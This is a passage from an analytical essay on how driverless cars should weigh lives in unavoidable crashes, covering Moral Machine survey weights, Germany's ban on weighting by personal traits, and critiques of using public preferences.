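Ratings such as those Gros and colleagues collected are even harder to convert, because they have no units. In critical scenarios with animations, physical damage scored 4.63 and arrival time 1.84. Suppose a designer uses these scores as weights, with harm measured from 0 to 1 and delay in minutes. A certain death then gets a penalty of 4.63 and a three-minute delay gets 5.52, so the car would kill someone to avoid being three minutes late. Measuring delay in hours reduces the penalty for the same delay to 0.09. The participants can't have meant either trade-off, because nobody asked them to compare a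 specific amount of harm with a specific delay.

### What the tasks leave out

In the positioning task, the car can only move sideways. A real car could also slow down or wait, and those choices carry their own risks. In *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), experts discuss cases where the safest choice changes over time. Staying behind a vehicle may be safe at first, but waiting too long can become dangerous as the surrounding traffic changes. One expert argued that when keeping strictly to the speed limit would increase risk, a car should match the speed of surrounding traffic instead. A survey would need to show moving traffic and offer a choice of speeds to find out whether the public agrees.

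The German task also made every collision fatal, so severity depended only on the number of people involved. A planner has to compare different injuries, such as a broken leg for a cyclist and a bruise for a driver. Participants were told only that the overall chance of a collision was very small. They might choose differently if they knew whether it was one in a thousand or one in ten million.

Neither task covers what a car does after it hits someone, and a planner that weighs only the risk of collisions has no term for it. In 2023, Cruise lost its licence in San Francisco after one of its driverless taxis ran over a pedestrian and dragged her several metres. In another survey for his dissertation, Krügel found that people strongly preferred cars that could detect a collision and respond appropriately, and were willing to pay for the technology.

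## German rules against weighting people by personal traits

A driverless car in Germany may not lawfully favour the young over the old, however strongly a survey finds that the public would. The ban goes back to the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, a panel of lawyers, philosophers, engineers, carmakers and others led by Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge. Its report to the transport minister, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), recommended 20 rules, some of which parliament later wrote into law.

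### What the Ethics Commission decided

Most of the rules concern avoiding dilemmas rather than settling them. If a crash is unavoidable, rule 7 gives people priority over animals and property. Moral weights can express this priority only if no number of animals or amount of property can outweigh a person. If a person counts for 1.0 and a dog for 0.2, six dogs outweigh one person. A designer would therefore have to compare the danger to people before adding up any scores.

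Rule 9 covers choices between people and has four parts:

- Any distinction by personal features is strictly prohibited. The rule names age, gender, and physical or mental constitution.
- Nobody may offset victims against one another.
- General programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".
- People involved in creating the risks of mobility must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

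The second and third parts seem to conflict, since a car that reduces the number of victims may do so by killing one person instead of three. The Ethics Commission tries to reconcile them by looking at when the decision is made. It cites a 2006 ruling on the Aviation Security Act, which would have allowed the state to shoot down a hijacked plane. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because this would treat them as mere instruments. But a programmer doesn't know who the victims will be. If a general rule lowers everyone's risk equally, it is in everyone's interest when it is adopted, including the people it later kills. The Commission compares this with compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand.

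But the Ethics Commission refuses to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It leaves open an exception when several people are already in immediate danger and the only question is how many can be saved, and acknowledges that its members did not fully agree.

In Rule 8, the Ethics Commission challenges the idea of settling dilemmas by formula, even one whose moral weights leave out age and gender. A court can decide after the event that a driver who killed one person to save others acted unlawfully but was not culpable. The commission argues that such judgments depend on the circumstances and can't readily be turned into general instructions for a machine.

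### Why traits differ from numbers

The argument about equal risk reduction also helps explain why a rule based on personal traits is harder to defend than one based on the number of people. Suppose a car must kill either one person or three, and each of the four is equally likely to be the one who is alone. Everyone has a 50% chance of dying if the car picks a side at random, but only a 25% chance if it always saves the three.

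Now suppose the car must kill either a young person or an old one. Picking at random again gives each a 50% chance of dying. A rule that always saves the young lowers the young person's chance to zero and raises the old person's to 100%, and one person still dies. The old person has no reason to accept this rule beforehand, because they already know it would count against them.

The condition that everyone's risk falls equally is hard to meet even for a rule based only on the number of people, because someone who usually cycles alone will be in the smaller group more often than someone who travels in a full car.

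Weighting people by age also has a defence that weighting them by gender lacks. Everyone who is old was once young, so an age rule could give each person more protection early in life in return for less later. This argument resembles the "fair innings" attribute in the Dutch survey. But people who are already old when the rule takes effect would get less protection without having had more when they were young.

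The discrimination objection doesn't depend on these probabilities. If people have equal standing, a car shouldn't treat one person's life as worth less because of who that person is, even if most people would approve. A car using weights learned from the Moral Machine would do this explicitly, because respondents favoured executives over homeless people and fit people over large people. Scale makes the problem worse. One driver's prejudice affects the few people that driver meets, but bidt, a Bavarian institute for digital research, points out that similarly programmed cars would spread the same "automated morality" much more widely.

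Giving age zero weight is also a moral choice, and it ignores information about how many years of life are at stake. TUM's *World’s first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview about the choice between hitting a child and hitting an older person, has the headline "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies". Taken literally, this is impossible, because any program that handles such a crash affects who dies, even if it keeps the car on course. A more defensible claim is that programmers shouldn't make this decision by ranking people.

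### What section 1e requires

In 2021, parliament added section 1e to the Road Traffic Act. It covers cars that can drive without a human driver in an approved area. Under the current text, in the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), such a car needs an accident-avoidance system that

- is designed to avoid and reduce harm,
- takes the importance of different legal interests into account when harm to one of them is unavoidable, with human life as the highest priority, and
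- provides for no further weighting by personal characteristics when danger to one human life or another is unavoidable.

Parliament therefore adopted the ban on using personal traits but not the ban on offsetting victims. Section 1e also does not explicitly require saving the larger number of people. A 2022 ordinance added that a car must not prioritize its own occupants' protection over other people's.

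Parliament amended section 1e in 2026, following the federal government's bill, *Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026). Cars can now qualify through an EU type approval as well as a German permit. The accident requirements in the consolidated text, which includes amendments up to 12 May 2026, have not changed since 2021.

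The EU regulation behind the new route (2022/1426) itself bans weighting by personal characteristics, so the route doesn't create an obvious loophole. The regulation also contains the rule about occupants and requires manufacturers to take road users' vulnerability into account.

The German ban applies to few vehicles so far. It has no equivalent in Sections 1a and 1b, which cover cars whose driver must be ready to take over. Parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, notes in *Autonomes Fahren* (2026) that driverless systems are not yet on the German market in significant numbers, although many cities are testing them in public transport.

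### The European expert group

An expert group appointed by the European Commission published recommendations on the ethics of connected and automated vehicles in September 2020. The group did not offer a concrete solution for every dilemma and wanted the public to help find solutions. The German panel, by contrast, ruled out some answers regardless of what the public prefers.

The European group also warned that a car may have difficulty switching from ordinary risk reduction to a special procedure for dilemmas. This is a problem for Noothigattu and colleagues' voting system, which would have to detect when technical and legal means have failed. The Munich planner avoids this problem by using much the same risk calculation throughout.

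### Removing age from the worked dilemma

In the brake-failure case with the invented weights from the 2018 model, staying on course saves a child and two adults in the car, and swerving saves three old people crossing on red. The scores change as follows when a designer sets weights to zero:

| Weights set to zero | Stay | Swerve | Chance of swerving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9 | 0.6 | 3.6% |
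| Young and old | 3.3 | 1.5 | 14% |
| Young, old and passenger | 3.0 | 1.5 | 18% |
| Young, old, passenger and crossing on red | 3.0 | 3.0 | 50% |

Section 1e clearly requires the second row. The 2022 ordinance probably requires the third, since a bonus for passengers puts everyone else's protection below theirs. In both rows, a car that always takes the higher score would still stay on course, and the three old people would die. In the third row, the car would stay on course only because of the red signal.

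In other cases, the ban changes who dies. Suppose the car carries one child and one adult, and the three old people are crossing legally. With all the weights in place, staying scores 2.8 and swerving scores 2.1, so the car stays on course and kills three people to save two. Without the age weights, staying scores 2.2 and swerving scores 3.0, so the car swerves.

A compliant version of the 2018 model would lose 12 of its 18 moral dimensions. A designer would have to remove young, old, infancy, pregnancy, male, female, large and fit. The other four, executive, doctor, homeless and criminal, aren't named in rule 9 but almost certainly count as personal characteristics under section 1e.

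### Features that stand in for age

Setting a trait's weight to zero removes its influence only if no other feature carries the same information. An inspector who searched the features of Noothigattu and colleagues' system for "age" would find nothing, but the system has separate weights for a boy, a man and an elderly man. A designer would have to make these weights equal to remove the age preference.

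Retraining a model can bring a deleted preference back under another name. Suppose a designer removes age and lets the model learn a weight for people shorter than 1.4 metres from the same survey answers. If 90% of short people are children, compared with 5% of everyone else, and respondents add 0.6 for a child but don't care about height, the new weight will be roughly

0.6 × (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.51

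If one person in five is a child, these figures imply that about 79% of children and 2% of adults are short. Children therefore still get 0.39 more than adults on average, about two thirds of the original bonus. The rule is also less accurate than the one it replaced, because it favours short adults and misses tall children.

Age can also affect decisions through the estimate of harm. Suppose the same impact would kill 10% of young adults and 20% of old people. A planner that minimises expected deaths would then give an old person twice as much protection, even though its formula puts no moral weight on age. It is unclear whether this counts as weighting by a personal characteristic. The planner treats every death as equally bad, but it still uses people's physical constitution to decide who faces the danger.

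A car can use age to predict how people will move without ranking them. For example, it might slow down near children because they may run into the road, and banning that would make the car more dangerous. A regulator would therefore have to ask what a feature does in the system as well as whether it correlates with age.

### Finding a breach

Readable weights make such checks much easier. An inspector can see a bonus of 0.6 next to "young". For a stand-in for age, such as height, the inspector can multiply the feature's weight by the difference in how common it is among children and adults, as in the calculation above. These checks work only if the listed weights determine the car's decisions.

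With a neural network, the inspector would have to test behaviour instead, for example by running the same simulated crash with a child and then with an adult. If the car changes its path, something related to age has affected the decision, but the inspector can't tell from the test whether the network gives the child more weight or predicts that the child will move differently. If the path stays the same, a preference based on age might still appear in another crash.

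The Road Traffic Act doesn't explicitly require manufacturers to publish their weights. Under section 1f, they must supply a system description and make a binding declaration to the Federal Motor Transport Authority that the car meets the requirements. Section 1g requires the vehicle's keeper to store data about accidents and near-accidents, including position, speed, acceleration and the software version. The list doesn't include the other paths the car evaluated, their scores or how the car classified the people involved. An investigator who suspected discrimination would probably need the manufacturer's software to reconstruct the decision.

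### Distinctions that remain open

Giving more protection to people outside vehicles seems compatible with the rules. Riding a bicycle is a situation, not a personal trait, and the Ethics Commission wants cars to pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users. A wheelchair user is a harder case because the need for extra room comes partly from a disability, which falls under physical constitution. It would be perverse for the ban to stop a car from leaving that room, so the ban makes more sense as a rule against judging whose life matters more.

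The rules are less clear on whether a car may give less weight to people who break the law. Neither rule 9 nor section 1e mentions law-breaking, and crossing on red is an action rather than a personal trait. A penalty may therefore be lawful, and the Munich planner's responsibility term similarly reduces the weight on a rule-breaker's risk. But a young child or a confused adult may not understand the signal, and exempting them would mean considering age or mental constitution again. It is also unclear why a minor offence should determine who dies, as it does under the fixed penalty in the third row of the table.

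The rules are hardest to apply when both the number of people and the car's own passengers matter. Suppose the car has one adult inside, its brakes have failed, and it is heading for the three old people crossing on red. With the age and passenger weights removed, staying on course scores 1.0 and swerving scores 1.5, so the car swerves and kills its passenger. The Ethics Commission says that nobody has a duty to sacrifice themselves for others, which counts against swerving. Its possible exception for people already in danger may not apply, because the passenger is safe until the car turns. But rule 9 forbids those who create traffic risks from sacrificing uninvolved people, which counts against staying on course if the pedestrians qualify as uninvolved. The rules don't specify whether someone crossing on red qualifies.

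## The dispute over letting public preferences set the weights

*The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) quotes Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the researchers behind the Moral Machine, on the German Ethics Commission's rules. He sees nothing wrong with trusting well-informed specialists, but finds it unfortunate that citizens had no chance to voice their preferences, especially where the specialists disagreed.

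Asking policymakers to consider citizens' preferences is a much weaker demand than requiring cars to follow them. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), say that policymakers would benefit from knowing what citizens prefer. According to Hölzer, Bonnefon explained that the survey website included social status to highlight the limits of using such experiments to inform policy. Noothigattu and colleagues went further, using the same data to build a system that acts on the public's averaged weights. Most of the objections apply more strongly to that system than to the survey.

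Listening to the public also has a practical justification, because people can refuse to use a machine whose ethics they dislike. *The Moral Psychology of AI* calls this the "Ethical Opt-Out". Even a morally perfect car can't save lives if nobody buys it. But the 2016 surveys by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan showed that people may not buy the car they consider most moral. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, report that respondents rated their willingness to buy a car at 50 out of 100 if it protected them and their family, and at 19 if it would sacrifice them. A company worried about opt-outs would therefore build a car that protects its passengers. Savulescu and colleagues conclude that governments shouldn't leave the choice to the market, and may have to use incentives or even coercion.

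### What people prefer and what is right

Harris (2019), in *The Immoral Machine*, rejects the whole approach. He reconstructs it in four steps: find out what the public prefers, use this to claim popular acceptance, treat the acceptance as a moral licence, and so obtain "permission" to program cars to spare or condemn people outside them. The argument fails at the third step, because even if millions of people agreed that executives matter more than homeless people, they would all be wrong.

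Savulescu and colleagues make the same point with a preference that the Moral Machine website never tested. In smaller studies, many people favoured compatriots over foreigners, and some discriminated by race. The website would probably have found a preference for one's own ethnic group if it had tested for one, but no car should act on that preference, however strong it is. A learned weight measures how strongly a feature affects people's choices but doesn't show whether the feature should affect them.

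Dewitt, Fischhoff and Sahlin (2019) side with the critics in *'Moral machine' experiment is no basis for policymaking*, a letter to *Nature*. Etienne does too in *When AI Ethics Goes Astray*, calling the approach deeply incompatible with a moral investigation. He also sees theories of computational social choice, which combine many people's preferences by algorithm, as a great danger to democracies. Rigley (2022), in a summary with the same title as Etienne's paper, describes what the website recorded as "fickle, contradictory, and error-prone moral compasses".

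The best reply is that ethicists can't supply an agreed answer either. Suppose a trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it towards one other person. Utilitarians say the bystander must divert it, and some deontologists say the bystander must not. Savulescu and colleagues point out that strict egalitarians should presumably flip a coin, because this gives all six people a 50% chance of survival. Somebody has to choose between these views, and Savulescu and colleagues warn that ignoring the public would replace the tyranny of the majority with "the tyranny of the unusual few". Philosophers' intuitions aren't obviously better than other people's. Paulo and colleagues cite a study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, who found no evidence that philosophical expertise reduces the influence of wording and order on moral judgments.

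This reply weakens the philosophers' claim to authority but does little to strengthen the public's. The stronger version is that preferences are evidence, which people can outweigh or explain away. Savulescu and colleagues think that an intuition deserves more trust if people in different cultures share it and nobody can trace it to prejudice. The preference for saving more lives does fairly well on that test. The preference for the young does less well because its strength varies so much between countries. The part of that preference that countries share supports, at most, some positive weight on youth, and doesn't establish whether the weight should be 0.1 or 0.6.

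Harris also appeals to the law. In 1884, an English court heard the case of shipwrecked sailors who had killed and eaten their cabin boy to survive. The sailors faced a murder charge even though they had acted out of necessity, and Harris argues that a car's programmers can't assume a permission the sailors lacked. Paulo and colleagues reply that parliaments can change the law, and that public preferences may inform those changes. They add that the sailors made an individual decision in an emergency, whereas a regulator writes a general rule in advance.

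That difference doesn't clearly help the regulator. Paulo and colleagues explain that German law would excuse the sailors because it is too much to ask people to sacrifice themselves. A programmer in an office has no such excuse. A general rule needs another justification, such as the claim that it lowers everyone's risk.

Harris's own work shows how hard it is to derive a weight from theory alone. *Collective reflective equilibrium, algorithmic bioethics and complex ethics* credits him with two influential ideas about allocating medical resources. One is the fair innings argument, in which about 70 years is a fair share of life. The other is that everyone wants the best chance of a long and good life, and justice requires treating everyone's claim to that chance equally. A designer who applied the first idea to cars might give people over 70 less weight and treat everyone younger alike,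 while one who applied the second would give age no weight.

### Who answered

Reweighting responses to match the population can partly correct for the Moral Machine's surplus of young, educated male volunteers. Suppose young men are 50% of respondents but 15% of the population, and they spare the young in 80% of cases, compared with 70% for everyone else. The raw figure is 75% and the reweighted one is 71.5%.

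Savulescu and colleagues are not very worried about the problem, because the dataset includes many thousands of answers from other groups and no demographic trait reversed any of the nine preferences. But reweighting and the check for reversed preferences cover only the traits the website asked about. If people who enjoy moral puzzles answer differently from others of the same age and education, collecting another 40 million answers from people who enjoy such puzzles wouldn't correct the bias.

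A better test for self-selection is to survey people who didn't seek out the Moral Machine website. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) gave a simplified version of the website's choices to quasi-representative samples in the United States and the United Kingdom, totalling 2,352 people after exclusions. When participants had to favour one side, the results closely matched the Moral Machine's global pattern. Self-selection therefore probably didn't create the main preferences, at least in these two countries. It could still have changed their size, which matters when the numbers are used as weights.

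Even a perfect sample can produce an unfair result when people vote on their own survival. Paulo and colleagues imagine a population that is 70% elderly and votes to save the elderly over the young. They think a majority's judgment should carry some weight when it isn't directed against an identifiable minority, but most of the personal traits in the Moral Machine divide people into such groups.

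### An option to treat people equally

Bigman and Gray were mainly concerned that the Moral Machine gave people no way to say that a trait shouldn't matter. They randomly assigned participants to two groups. One group had to choose, for example, between cars that kill elderly people to save children and cars that do the opposite. The other group could also choose to "treat the lives of children and elderly people equally".

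In a second study of 843 Americans, they reworded the third option so that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature. The table combines figures from their article with figures that Paulo and colleagues took from its supplement.

| Feature | When forced to choose | Chose equal treatment, first wording | Chose equal treatment, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
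| Gender | 87.7% save women | 97.9% | 92.6% |
| Age | 96.1% save children | 77.3% | 61.1% |
| Number of lives | 99.6% save more | 39.7% | 17.9% |

Under the first wording, only 22.2% wanted cars to save children over the elderly, compared with 96.1% of those forced to choose. Because people were randomly assigned a question, roughly 74% would apparently save the children if they had to choose but would prefer that the car ignore age, and may see age only as a tie-breaker.

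A weight model can't represent this. In the sigmoid formula, choosing children 96.1% of the time implies a utility difference of 3.2, which is very large, yet most people who had the option of a zero difference chose it. As in the kidney survey, people can reliably choose one option without valuing it much more than the other.

Awad and colleagues object that the wording favoured equality, because only the first two options mention killing. They suggest that people would have found the equality option less attractive if it had said that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". They also point out that support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions under the second wording, which does mention killing. With that wording, 53.1% of people wanted cars to spare those who obey the law over those who break it.

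The objection is fair, but it doesn't show that the original result was right. Most people still chose to ignore age under the less flattering wording, and large majorities ignored gender, fitness and status. In a third study, Bigman and Gray asked 993 people which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One car's decisions depended only on features of the situation, such as the number of lives, while the other's also depended on age, gender and status. Of those asked, 89.9% chose the first car.

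Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data. After the 13 dilemmas, users could open a page with nine sliders and set how much each factor should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, equal treatment was the most common setting for gender, fitness, swerving, and passengers against pedestrians, but not for age, number of lives, lawfulness, or humans against pets. On these eight factors, the slider settings broadly matched the choices people made in the dilemmas. They clearly differed only on social status, where people had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but set the slider to equal treatment. Awad and colleagues accept that users would probably be unhappy if cars acted on that bias.

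The slider settings are weaker evidence about age than they seem. Each slider started at an estimate based on the user's own answers, and Paulo and colleagues suspect that people didn't want to contradict the choices they had just made. Someone who had spared the young several times would have had to drag the slider back to the middle to indicate that age shouldn't matter.

Hölzer disputes one of the figures in the table. Paulo and Kirchmair's 2025 book relies on the finding that 81.6% of people in the second study wanted to save more lives even when given an equality option. Hölzer thinks the supplement gives the figures the other way round, with 81.6% for equal treatment and 17.9% for saving more lives. Hölzer's reading seems unlikely, because it would mean that support for saving more lives fell from 60% in the first study to 18% in the second. That is a much larger change than the one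 on lawfulness, which Bigman and Gray call the only substantial departure.

It is also unclear what people meant by treating lives equally. Paulo and colleagues distinguish between ignoring a trait and choosing at random. Ignoring age means giving it a weight of zero. No weight can produce a lottery between five people and one, because the formula always selects the side with the higher score. A lottery would also kill the larger group half of the time, and almost nobody in Bigman and Gray's first study wanted cars to save fewer people.

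Suppose a designer uses the second study to set the age weight. If the 38.8% who favour the young each want a bonus of 0.6 and nearly everyone else wants zero, the average is about 0.23 and the median is zero. A system that uses the average would favour children, against the stated wishes of most people.

### Rare cases and artificial ones

Jaques (2019), in *Why the moral machine is a monster*, reports that engineers often complain that these dilemmas are extremely rare and that discussing them may scare people away from a technology that could make roads safer. Savulescu and colleagues insist that cars will face similar situations. If a woman pushes a stroller into the road and a car has no time to brake, it may have to choose between hitting them and swerving towards someone else.

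Because these cases are rare, the weights matter less than good brakes, but a designer still has to decide what the car should do in the case of the stroller. Paulo and colleagues add that as self-driving cars eliminate crashes caused by human error, the crashes that remain will get more attention. They also expect that preferences may change, so a rule that people accept in 2023 might no longer be acceptable in 2033. Anyone who used learned weights would therefore have to keep updating them.

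The artificiality of the dilemmas is a more serious problem. Paulo and colleagues defend unrealistic dilemmas by arguing that the contrast between answers matters more than any single answer. If people respond differently to two cases that differ in only one feature, the feature matters to them, even if neither case could happen. This is a good reason to use the survey to discover moral dimensions, but it does little to justify using the weights in a planner, which compares small risks instead of certain deaths.

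Hölzer finds the same gap in Paulo and Kirchmair's book. They set aside the chance that an object is a person or that a crash will kill when they defend thought experiments, but they tell regulators that "probabilities matter". Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz but writes here as a doctoral candidate, wants policymakers to rely on studies that reflect what cars can detect and estimate.

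His own answer is to brake. He points to a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, which lets a car swerve only if

- this is at least as safe for everyone as braking,
- it doesn't cause a collision with anyone in the car's predicted path, and
- it doesn't force a vehicle in the other lane to brake unmanageably hard.

A car that followed this rule would almost never use a moral weight. Hölzer's main argument for the rule is that braking also has a more predictable result than swerving. But the rule doesn't help in the Moral Machine's own scenario, where the brakes have failed, and the harm usually falls on whoever is already in front of the car. In effect, the rule gives staying on course a very large weight, whereas the public was nearly indifferent between staying on course and swerving.

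### A choice that becomes a rule

Jaques's central objection is that "an algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy". She treats the rarity and artificiality of the dilemmas as secondary. Moral Machine participants judge what one car should do on one occasion, although their answer would govern every car. She thinks people should instead ask what kind of world the rule would create.

She gives three examples. If cars always spared babies over the elderly, old people could no longer safely visit a supermarket car park full of children. If cars swerved onto the pavement to avoid anyone in the road, everyone would be safer walking in the road than on the pavement. If cars didn't try to spare pedestrians who cross illegally, jaywalking would in effect carry the death penalty.

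The first example is exaggerated if the rule applies only to unavoidable crashes. Suppose cars kill one in 50,000 old pedestrians a year, and in one of every 100 of these deaths the car could have spared the old person only by hitting a young one. If cars currently hit the old and the young equally often in such cases, always sparing the young would double those deaths. This would raise an old pedestrian's annual risk by one in five million, which is too little to stop anyone from going to a supermarket. But if a planner multiplied every small risk by an age weight, cars would pass old people a little more closely in ordinary driving. Jaques's objection is much stronger against that design. In either case, the extra risk always falls on the same people, which is unfair even if the risk is small.

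Surveys can also cover policies. Bigman and Gray asked people how cars should be programmed and, in their third study, which car they wanted on the road. Jaques herself wonders whether someone could build a game as popular as the Moral Machine around questions about rules. But even when asked about policy, a narrow majority in the second study disagreed with her and wanted cars to favour people who obey the law.

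Jaques would remove every weight on a personal trait, partly because the categories are crude. "Criminal" covers both someone convicted of using marijuana and a mass murderer, and no one can calculate a stranger's value to society. She would also drop the penalty for crossing illegally. She would use guardrails, better crossings and clear sightlines to make the dilemmas less common, and perhaps leave the remaining ones to chance. The street improvements seem worthwhile whatever one thinks about weights, but leaving the rest to chance is harder to accept when one group is larger than the other.

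### Who is responsible for an average

After a fatal crash, a manufacturer might say that it only used the weights the public wanted. Harris anticipates this defence with a reconstruction in which popular agreement gives permission to whoever programs the car. Savulescu and colleagues likewise say that deciding ethical questions by referendum would abandon ethical expertise and professional responsibility.

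Saying that the public chose the weights would be a poor excuse for a manufacturer, because the public's answers alone don't determine them. Someone also decides which features to ask about, how to word the options, how to combine the answers, and how to scale the result against comfort and speed. Whoever leaves out an option to treat all ages equally affects the age weight more than any single respondent does.

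Readable weights can help here, because they let an investigator ask who approved a bonus of 0.6 and why. Citing a survey answers only half of that question, since whoever set the number also needs reasons to defend it. Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu similarly say in *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making* that referendums on health care often produce coarse results that miss the reasoning behind people's preferences.

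### Testing preferences against ethical theories

Savulescu and colleagues propose a procedure, Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice, that keeps someone responsible for the reasons behind the weights. It adapts a method associated with Rawls, in which a person adjusts their judgments about particular cases and their general principles until the two fit together. Here, the judgments come from surveys, and a group of policymakers, ethicists, lawyers, other experts and citizens tests them.

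The group first screens the survey data. It discards answers that depend on mood, wording or question order, and checks that respondents represent the population, understood the issue and had time to think. If possible, it also compares what people say with what they do. For example, some studies with virtual reality or real decisions about animals suggest that people are more willing to sacrifice a few to save many than their survey answers imply.

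The group then compares the remaining preferences with the main ethical theories. A preference gains support from each theory it fits. The group drops popular preferences that most reasonable theories reject, and policies that neither the public nor the theories support. Savulescu and colleagues illustrate this with three theories. Kantians hold that human dignity rules out sacrificing some people's rights for the good of others. Utilitarians want the most well-being overall. Contractualists ask what people would choose if they didn't know which person in the crash they would be.

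| Preference | Kantians | Utilitarians | Contractualists |
|---|---|---|---|
| More lives over fewer | Against trading lives | For | For |
| Women over men | Against | Against | Against |
| Young over old | Against | For | Probably for |

A learned weight on gender would become zero, and a weight on the number of lives would probably remain. The weight on age is harder to settle. Contractualists might favour the young because the young have lived less, but Savulescu and colleagues cite a study suggesting that people's choices are more complicated when they don't know who they will be. They admit they have no ready method for handling a widespread preference that some theories support and others reject.

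One way they suggest to resolve such conflicts is to give more weight to theories that better reflect the public's views. That would count the survey twice, once as the preference being tested and again as part of the test. The result also depends on which theories are included. Two of the three theories above may favor the young, but adding another egalitarian theory would produce a tie. The group therefore faces much the same problem as a designer who has to combine voters' weights.

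Comparing preferences with theories seems more useful for exposing the assumptions behind a weight. In research by one of the three philosophers, participants always prioritised non-disabled over disabled people in emergencies, even when the disability was mild. A utilitarian could defend this only if disability greatly reduced well-being, but surveys suggest that disabled people are often highly satisfied with their lives. A weight based on such preferences may therefore rest on a factual mistake that nobody could detect from the number alone.

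The screening may have to be stricter than Savulescu and colleagues suggest. They consider the Moral Machine's results fairly robust, partly because people answered similarly whether they saw pictures or read text. But leaving out an option to treat everyone equally affected the answers much more than the format did. A group that took this seriously would survey people again about age, gender, fitness and status before comparing those weights with any theory.

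Even then, the procedure mostly helps a designer decide whether to keep a weight, and rarely how large to make it. In the earlier brake-failure case, a child counts for 1.6 and an old person for 0.7, a ratio of about 2.3. A utilitarian who counts remaining years might give a child with 70 years left seven times the weight of someone with ten. Both ratios fit the judgment that cars should favour the young, but they can lead to different decisions when the two groups differ in size.

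### Human rights as a tie-breaker

In their book, Paulo and Kirchmair adopt this procedure and add a rule for unclear cases. According to Hölzer, they use human rights to break ties because these rights express long-standing international agreement on fundamental values. Their example is age, on which surveys conflict and Kantians and utilitarians disagree. Since most jurisdictions ban age discrimination, the human rights rule sets the age weight to zero.

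This leaves public opinion with a limited role. Paulo and Kirchmair recommend that cars reduce risk above all, put humans first, ignore personal characteristics, save the greatest number, respect traffic rules, and interfere or deliberately kill as little as possible. The public's support for saving more lives helps justify the rule about saving the greatest number, but its preference for saving executives over homeless people has no influence.

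Hölzer likes the proposal but doubts that human rights add a new moral reason. Kantians had already rejected age as a criterion, so the appeal to rights mainly gives legal authority to one side of the existing argument. He also notes that the tie-breaker can exclude a policy without identifying the right one. Penalties of 0.1 and 0.5 for crossing illegally may both be compatible with human rights, and a designer would still have to pick one.

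Setting a weight to zero doesn't guarantee equal treatment either. Hölzer explains that sensors have more difficulty detecting small figures, which disadvantages children, and that a perception system may recognise some groups less reliably because its training data contains too few of them. Suppose a car detects 99% of adults and 95% of children in time to avoid them. Even with no age weight in its planner, it would miss children five times as often as adults. Engineers can reduce such differences by collecting more examples and testing each group separately, but Hölzer doesn't expect the differences to disappear. He therefore wants policymakers to decide how much of this inequality is acceptable.
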